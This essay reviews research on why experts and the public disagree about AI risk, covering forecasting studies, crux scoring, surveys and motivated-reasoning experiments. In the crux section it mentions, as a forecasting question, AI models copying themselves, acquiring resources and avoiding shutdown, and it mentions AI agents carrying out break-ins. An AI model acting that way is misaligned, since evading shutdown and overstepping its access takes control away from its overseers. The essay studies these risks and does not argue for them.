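In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

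The organizers recruited 22 people. The eleven "skeptics" had each put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers found many of the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

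Participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that left the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion explains little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said the reason was how policymakers were responding to AI.

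The two sides seemed to understand each other, since each could summarize the other's best arguments well. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Scholars who have taken part in other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

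### Scoring a crux

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organizers then calculated how likely the participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

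Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's forecast of catastrophe will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts must average 25%, because someone who expected the evidence to lower their forecast on average should already have lowered it. But the participant can still expect the forecast to move. There is a 20% chance that it will fall by 18.8 points and an 80% chance that it will rise by 4.7, so the expected size of the change is about 7.5 points.

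Rosenberg and colleagues scored cruxes on a logarithmic scale instead of in percentage points, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, the uncertainty in a forecast *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when someone is certain and highest when *p* is 50%. A crux's value is the expected reduction in a person's uncertainty. With logarithms to base 10, the participant's uncertainty is 0.244 now and will average 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or 0.232, once it is known whether the event happened. The crux therefore removes about 5% of the participant's uncertainty on average. Among real cruxes, each participant's own best one removed 5.3% of the uncertainty for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

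The question expected to do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The organizers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant and estimated how much closer the answer would bring each pair. In the median pair, the skeptic forecast 0.2% and the concerned participant forecast 22.9%.

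| What evaluators conclude | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can do all three | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No such conclusion by 2030 | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining the two participants' estimates gives the first outcome a 22% chance. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale, resolving the crux would reduce the disagreement by about 5%.

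If the evaluators did reach that conclusion, this pair would disagree more. They can expect to disagree less only because both think that conclusion is unlikely, and the concerned participant would worry less if the evaluators didn't reach it. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are relevant to this crux but don't settle it, because evaluators would have to conclude that models can do all three things.

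Some of the other possible cruxes were policies. The table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe if the policy comes into force by 2030 and if it does not.

| Policy | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 9% | 21.75% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| A US rule requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
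| An international AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% | 22.2% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The second row gives opponents of licensing only weak evidence that testing doesn't work. Participants spent at most ten minutes on each of these forecasts, and most seem to have considered everything that might be different in a world with the policy, not just the policy's effects. A government might require tests because AI had become alarming, and in the forecasts that added danger could cancel out the benefit of the tests.

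### Expectations about the long run

Events before 2030 would hardly change the beliefs that caused most of the gap between the two groups. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population.

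Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the gap to wider differences in worldview. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior first. These disagreements are factual because they concern what is likely and what counts as good evidence, though no single experiment could settle them.

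The study's main measurements were probability forecasts, which could not have detected a disagreement about values. Two people who give different probabilities for the same event disagree about a fact, whatever their values are. The organizers didn't ask whether a government should license AI, or how bad a tyranny would be compared with extinction. Two participants with the same forecast might have wanted opposite policies.

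Values or group loyalty might also have influenced the forecasts themselves. For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. These people were well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably took such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but their data can't rule out social pressure.

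### How the forecasts have done so far

The skeptics came from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By 2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

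These scores don't show that the concerned side is right about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate forecasters didn't have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the rest. The results also cover all the superforecasters in the tournament, not just those who were later among the eleven skeptics.

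How much a skeptic should change their mind depends on why they were skeptical. Some argued that AI wouldn't become powerful enough to threaten humanity before 2100, and rapid progress gives them good reason to raise their estimates of the risk. Others argued mainly that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics gives them little reason to reconsider. In 2023, the median skeptic said they would put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10% if it didn't.

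A government that waits for experts to agree about AI risk before it acts will probably still be waiting in 2030. Participants estimated that resolving the best shared crux would leave about 95% of the median pair's disagreement in place. Several surprising events together might have a larger effect, but the organizers didn't ask about combinations. Better questions might also help. In a related study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to develop questions about AI. Judging by eight superforecasters' answers, these were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites.

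### When 1% and 25% lead to the same policy

Governments may not need to wait for experts to agree on the risk. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". The median forecast for a disaster of that size before 2100 was 1% among the skeptics and 32% among the concerned group.

The argument works well for measures with small downsides. Suppose that requiring companies to report dangerous incidents would halve the risk, cutting a 1% risk by 0.5 percentage points and a 25% risk by 12.5 points. If the downsides were only as bad as an extra 0.1 points of risk, people with either forecast should support the requirement.

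It works less well for a single AGI project, because the project could cause a disaster of its own. Suppose the project would halve the risk of catastrophe but raise the risk of tyranny by 2 percentage points. The break-even ratio is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25, for someone who puts the initial risk of catastrophe at 1%, and 12.5 divided by 2, or 6.25, for someone who puts it at 25%. If both think tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, the first should oppose the project and the second should support it. They could still agree on incident reporting in the meantime.

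### Arguments on a podcast

Unlike forecasts, arguments can contain value judgments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for such judgments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Their September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

They used three language models to break each guest's argument into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for pairs of premises that couldn't both be true. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

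Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40% were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about evaluations. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks lasting control is impossible.

This method can detect disagreements about values, and it found more of them when the subject was AI companionship, where they made up about a third of the disagreements in a small sample. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that, but he thought human company was better in itself.

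People often leave their values unstated, so the models also inferred missing premises. About 42% of the evaluations they recorded were implied rather than stated. Koçak and colleagues add that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion, even though its participants had months to bring up their values. This is weaker support than it seems, because the participants were asked to explain a gap between probabilities, which values don't directly explain.

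The method could also miss disagreement about how bad one outcome is compared with another, which is the kind of value disagreement that matters most for centralization. Ada and Ben can both say that tyranny and pandemics are terrible. The models would detect no disagreement there, even if Ben thinks tyranny is twice as bad as a pandemic and Ada thinks they are equally bad. The difference would show up only if someone compared the two directly, perhaps by saying that liberty is worth some extra danger. People are more likely to do that when discussing what governments should do than when discussing whether AI will kill everyone.

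### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts about both of the dangers that divide people over centralization. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

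The experts rated AI with dangerous capabilities and extreme centralization of power among the five most severe risks. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance above 10% for both dangers. But these are averages for the whole panel, so we can't tell from them whether most experts feared both dangers about equally or half feared dangerous capabilities and the other half feared centralization.

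The severity scale also makes disagreements about values hard to see. Its top rating, catastrophe, covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to civilization such as a permanent authoritarian takeover. If all of these are equally severe, *r* in the break-even sum is 1 for a choice between a million deaths and a permanent tyranny, and a death is as bad as losing $100,000. An expert who thought permanent tyranny was far worse than a million deaths could not rate it any higher. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent, and suggest that such a takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

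The written explanations could reveal some differences in values, but the ratings mix disagreements about values with disagreements about facts. The experts also rated how responsible various groups were for dealing with each risk, and gave the highest ratings to AI developers and to governments and other rule-makers. "Responsible" covered who is able to act, who ought to act, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. Experts who gave different ratings could therefore disagree about who is able to act, which is a factual question, or about who ought to act, which is partly a question of values.

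### Two research fields that rarely talk to each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics papers mostly dealt with injustice and other harms that AI already causes, while safety papers mostly dealt with dangers that more capable systems might pose. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models and weak governance, although people sometimes describe them as rival camps with different values.

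A language model classified 95.4% of the papers from the two fields as not engaging substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, and 59 tried to connect the two fields' concerns.

This design could not have detected a disagreement about values, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say comparing the fields' worldviews was beyond their study's scope. A researcher might study biased hiring software because she thinks extinction is unlikely, because she cares more about people suffering now, or because it is her area of expertise. The topic of her paper doesn't show which reason she had.

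### Philosophy is not the same as values

The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* claims that "Most AI debates aren't really about evidence." The institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, thinks people fill the gaps in the evidence with philosophical and political intuitions. It lists five underlying disagreements:

- whether language models could be conscious
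- whether governments should regulate AI before harm appears or learn from experience
- whether more capable AI will tend to share human values
- whether language models can produce genuinely new explanations
- whether AI will replace human workers or make them more productive

The essay has no data, so it can't show how common these disagreements are or how often they are about values. But most of its examples are disputes about facts. Whether AI will replace workers is a question about what will happen, even if someone's philosophy affects their answer. So is whether capable AI will share human values, although people would first have to agree on what counts as sharing them.

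The second disagreement most resembles the dispute over centralization, and it involves both facts and values. People who want early rules may believe that the first serious accident could be irreversible, which is a factual claim. They may also be more cautious than opponents who accept the same probabilities. The institute describes the choice as one between deep political instincts, which makes it seem less open to evidence than it is. Researchers could study, for example, how often governments have repealed bad rules and how often they have acted in time after a first accident.

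In its essay, the Cosmos Institute suggests that people's views on different AI questions go together partly because some people trust formal arguments more than accumulated experience. Rosenberg and colleagues saw a similar difference between the two groups in their adversarial collaboration, and they propose checking whether it also appears in debates about other subjects. If it did, that would be better evidence of a general difference in how people reason than anything either group says about AI.

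### A way to detect both kinds of disagreement

None of these studies asked people to choose a policy after accepting the same probabilities, which is the most direct way to test for a disagreement about values. Researchers could recruit pairs of experts who disagree about a single AGI project and ask them to choose again using the probabilities that Ada and Ben shared. Pairs who still chose differently would disagree at least partly about values, if they had really accepted the figures.

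The researchers could then vary the rise in the risk of tyranny until each person changed their answer, which would show how bad that person thinks tyranny is compared with catastrophe. For example, someone who stopped supporting the project when the rise exceeded 1.5 points would be treating tyranny as twice as bad as catastrophe.

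## Surveys and experiments on how political identity shapes beliefs about AI risk

When Ada and Ben disagreed only about how much centralizing AI would raise the risk of tyranny, research on institutions could in principle have settled the matter. But suppose Ben's friends all distrust governments and would think less of him if he didn't. He might accept every study that supports his higher estimate and look hard for flaws in the rest. He and Ada would still disagree about a fact, but more evidence might do little to bring their estimates closer.

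Psychologists call this identity-protective cognition, the tendency to accept or reject factual claims according to what one's group believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain why it can make sense for an individual. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion goes against their group can lose friends, trust and even work. It becomes harmful when everyone reasons this way, because a democracy then takes much longer to agree on the facts.

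This argument applies less well to people whose opinions do affect the outcome, such as a regulator deciding whether to block a model. But some of them have more to lose. A researcher who concluded that her employer's models were too dangerous to release might have to find another job.

Kahan and colleagues think political division over factual questions is rare. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics work or whether cell phones cause cancer, and on such questions people at every level of scientific knowledge usually accept the best evidence. People start to divide when opposing answers to a factual question come to signal membership in opposing groups.

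### Kahan's worldview scales

Dan Kahan's research group often measures people's loyalties on two scales instead of asking about their political party. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale runs roughly from the view that authority and rewards should depend on rank to the view that society should treat people as equals. The individualism-communitarianism scale runs roughly from the view that people should look after themselves to the view that society should look after them.

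Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians tend to take opposite sides in disputes over guns and most environmental and technological risks. The first group leans Republican and the second leans Democratic, though people with strong worldviews are often not very partisan.

Both worldviews contain reasons for and against centralizing AI, so it is hard to predict where either group would stand. An egalitarian communitarian might welcome government licensing but hate to see a few rich companies control the technology. A hierarchical individualist might like a national project under a strong leader but resent a regulator who tells businesses what they may release. This mix of reasons may make it harder for support or opposition to become a sign of group membership.

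### The skin cream and the gun ban

In their best-known experiment, Kahan and colleagues measured people's left-right politics, though they report that the worldview scales gave similar and even stronger results. In spring 2013 they asked 1,111 American adults about their politics and tested their numeracy, meaning their skill with numbers and habit of using them carefully. Each person then saw one of four versions of the same problem.

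In one version, researchers had supposedly tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. Comparing the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better, suggests that the cream works. But the rash got better for 75% of users and 84% of non-users, so the users did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

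The second version swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer. The other two versions used the same numbers, but the question was whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, politics made no meaningful difference, but numeracy helped a great deal. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered that version correctly, compared with only 57% for the gun ban version. Highly numerate people whose politics fit the correct answer to the gun ban version were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to get it right than those whose politics didn't. The gap was 25 points among less numerate people.

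Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people had used their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic only when a quick look at the table suggested an answer they disliked. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* objects that this mechanism is not motivated reasoning. On that view, politics affects whether people calculate, but those who calculate accept the answer they get.

If numeracy does widen political gaps, the people best able to understand a laboratory trial of a model's biological skills would also be the best at finding reasons to dismiss it. Educating the public or relying on experts could then make the dispute over AI worse.

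### Replications

Other researchers have mostly failed to find this effect of numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent replication that succeeded, in Australia, six that failed and three with mixed results. Some of the failures are weak evidence. A 2017 post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project pointed out that one had only 66 students, 1% of them conservative, so it could hardly compare conservatives with liberals.

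Stagnaro and colleagues answered that criticism by testing 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers for five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when it didn't. On gun control, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

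Several other large studies agree about numeracy but disagree about whether politics matters at all:

- A 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 people found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap, according to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.
- Yu and Opfer's own study of 1,000 Americans didn't find the effect when they sorted people by political identity, but did when they sorted them by what they already believed about gun control.
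- *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, and found almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans.
- Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked 974 people in Britain whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for extremism. People with the least authoritarian views were right 73% of the time when the correct answer was that support had fallen, and 57% when it had risen. Numeracy didn't widen the gap.

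Political identity seems to bias people's beliefs modestly on some topics. There is little reason to think that skill with numbers makes this bias worse, so an AI expert's command of the data is no reason to suspect the expert of bias.

### The objection from prior beliefs

Even the modest bias may not come from political motives. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard experiments often can't establish that political motives cause the difference. Democrats and Republicans differ in their loyalties but also in what they already believe about guns, perhaps because they have read different things. Their *Bayesian or biased?* (2020) makes a related criticism of experiments that seem to show that the most sophisticated thinkers are the most biased.

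People could show the pattern in Kahan's experiment without protecting any identity. Someone who has good reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may look twice at a table that seems to show the opposite, just as a student who calculates that a car is traveling at 3,000 miles an hour will check the arithmetic. The student has no emotional stake in the car's speed and probably wouldn't check an answer of 30.

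Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by first asking people for their position on the topic. After controlling for these prior beliefs, they still found that political identity had an effect of about 8 points, while prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6. One question can't capture everything a person has read about guns, so prior beliefs may also account for some of the 8 points.

Yu and Opfer's results fit the innocent explanation better. In their sample, political identity was only weakly related to views on gun control, and those views, rather than political identity, predicted which answers people got right. Prior beliefs had the same kind of effect on the skin cream problem, even though people's opinions about a skin cream are unlikely to threaten their friendships.

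### Whether one side is more rigid

People on each side of a political argument often think the other side ignores evidence. Psychologists disagree about whether conservatives are more rigid, both sides are about equally rigid, or rigidity is greatest at the two extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought supporters of all three views together to design a test. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity but agreed unanimously on only one, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

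Bowes and colleagues ran two studies in 2022 with a total of 6,181 Americans. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each one, and then rated it again. The researchers matched statements that favored opposite sides. For example, some people read that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, while others read that state economies do better under Republican governors. The evidence came from universities that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

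Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of people moved toward the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it. Liberals moved an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, compared with 17.7 and 12.8 for conservatives. People with more extreme views moved slightly less than moderates, and the far right moved least on some measures. All these differences were very small, and the research team still disagreed about whether they supported the view that conservatives are more rigid.

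The studies suggest that neither party is closed to evidence in general, even unflattering evidence. But people gave their second ratings right after reading, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Nobody checked whether the new beliefs lasted a month. The main advantage of the evidence they read was that both sides trusted its source, and an AI developer's report on its own model would lack that advantage.

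### Whether attitudes to AI follow party lines

In 2025 surveys by the Pew Research Center, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

By then, the parties had therefore not split over general worry about AI, but they had begun to split over trust in the government's control of it. A Republican was president at the time, so the gap may reflect who was in charge more than how either party views government power. If the gap reversed under a Democratic president, that would be good evidence that people judge central control by who holds it. They might then support limits that bind both parties, since each party expects to be out of power eventually.

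National totals can hide gaps between parties. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If voters were split evenly between two parties, that total could come from 70% agreement in each party, or from 100% in one and 40% in the other.

The dispute among experts and organizations doesn't follow party lines closely either. Think tanks on the left and the right came to the same conclusion about the government's testing program, and OpenAI backed both of the summer's open letters.

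Experts can hold beliefs to protect an identity unrelated to political party, though. An AI safety researcher and a superforecaster may vote the same way but belong to professional circles in which different estimates of the risk are normal. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk couldn't rule out loyalty to these circles as one reason its two groups failed to converge.

An experiment could test the effect of party loyalty more directly than a poll. Researchers could describe the same licensing plan to everyone, but tell half that President Trump proposed it and the other half that a leading Democrat did. They should ask separately whether the plan would reduce the risk of an attack and whether it would be a good law. If the two groups differed only on whether it would be a good law, that might only mean that people trust one politician more than the other to use the power well. If they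 also differed on whether it would reduce the risk, their politics would be affecting their beliefs about the facts.

### A talk at Harvard

Some evidence exists on how people respond to arguments about AI risk specifically. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

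About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies faced little outside interference. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

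| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People who knew little about the arguments changed their views most. This would be expected if people were responding to new information, because those who knew the arguments better had already heard much of what Soares said. But people who have argued about AI for years may also have more reputation to lose by changing their minds, so identity could produce the same pattern.

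The study can't separate these explanations because its survey had no questions about politics. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. People who had just heard him argue that AI could kill everyone may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

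### Three explanations of a political gap

If a future poll found that one party was much more worried than the other about open-weight models, the reason for the gap would matter a lot. Motivated reasoning could cause it, but so could trust in different sources or past exposure to different evidence.

Eva is 90% sure that publishing powerful models helps attackers more than defenders, and Finn is 50% sure. Four independent studies then find that defenders gain more. If each study has an 80% chance of being right, Finn's confidence should fall to 20% after the first study and below 1% after the fourth. Eva's confidence depends on how she treats the studies.

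| How Eva treats the studies | After one study | After four studies |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees that each has an 80% chance of being right | 69% | 3% |
| She distrusts the researchers and gives each a 55% chance | 88% | 80% |
| She rejects anything that contradicts her group | 90% | 90% |

In the first case, Eva and Finn differ only in what they knew beforehand. They still disagree after one study, and Finn might think Eva is stubborn, but she is reasoning correctly. More studies of the same quality will lead them to agree.

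In the second case, more studies from the same researchers will help only slowly. Eva and Finn need a study they both trust, so they should choose the testers together and agree on the method before anyone sees the results. For example, a company that opposes open models and one that publishes them could jointly hire a laboratory.

In the third case, neither more evidence nor a better source will help while the belief remains a sign of membership in Eva's group. Loyalty to the group sustains what looks like a factual dispute. Kahan and colleagues would try to prevent questions from becoming signs of group membership. A politician who presents an AI test result as a victory over the other party makes that harder.

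After one study, an Eva who distrusts the researchers and an Eva who rejects all contrary evidence are only 2 points apart, so a single experiment rarely identifies the cause. Even if Eva changed her opinion of a study after seeing its result, that wouldn't prove she was biased, because a very surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong. A better method is to compare people who start with the same probabilities and trust the same sources but have different politics. If they draw different conclusions from the same study, motivated reasoning becomes the most likely explanation.

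Someone may distrust a laboratory because it has a poor record, because it has published results that embarrassed their party, or for both reasons.

### What has reduced the bias

Kahan and colleagues doubted that better science education would end political disputes over facts, because people could use their new skills to defend their side. But in the larger replication, more numerate people were more accurate even when the correct answer went against their political views, so teaching these skills still seems worthwhile.

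Presenting the numbers more clearly also helps. Yu and Opfer replaced the table with number lines divided into colored sections that showed the proportions, and accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. It rose about as much for the skin cream as for gun control, so the number lines reduced mistakes in general rather than political bias in particular.

In their first experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues showed people the same problem again with a written explanation of the calculation. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the political bias hardly changed, perhaps because many people skipped the explanation. In the second, with 1,004 people, they put the percentages directly into the table, and the bias fell substantially. They also describe an earlier study by other researchers in which a simple graph reduced biased readings of an uncertain forecast about gun laws.

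People who publish AI safety tests should report success rates before raw counts, which would be easy to do. Suppose that 30 of 200 novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 12 of 60 complete it without. A reader who compares 30 with 12 will think the model helped, but the success rates are 15% with the model and 20% without it. Testers should also give the margin of error alongside these rates, which is wide for groups this small.

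Presenting a study's numbers more clearly can correct a misreading of it, but can't make people trust the laboratory that ran it. It also helps less with the parts of the AI dispute where no simple comparison exists. For example, nobody can calculate the chance that a single project would become tyrannical from a table of successes and failures, so people have to rely more on their prior beliefs and on whom they trust.
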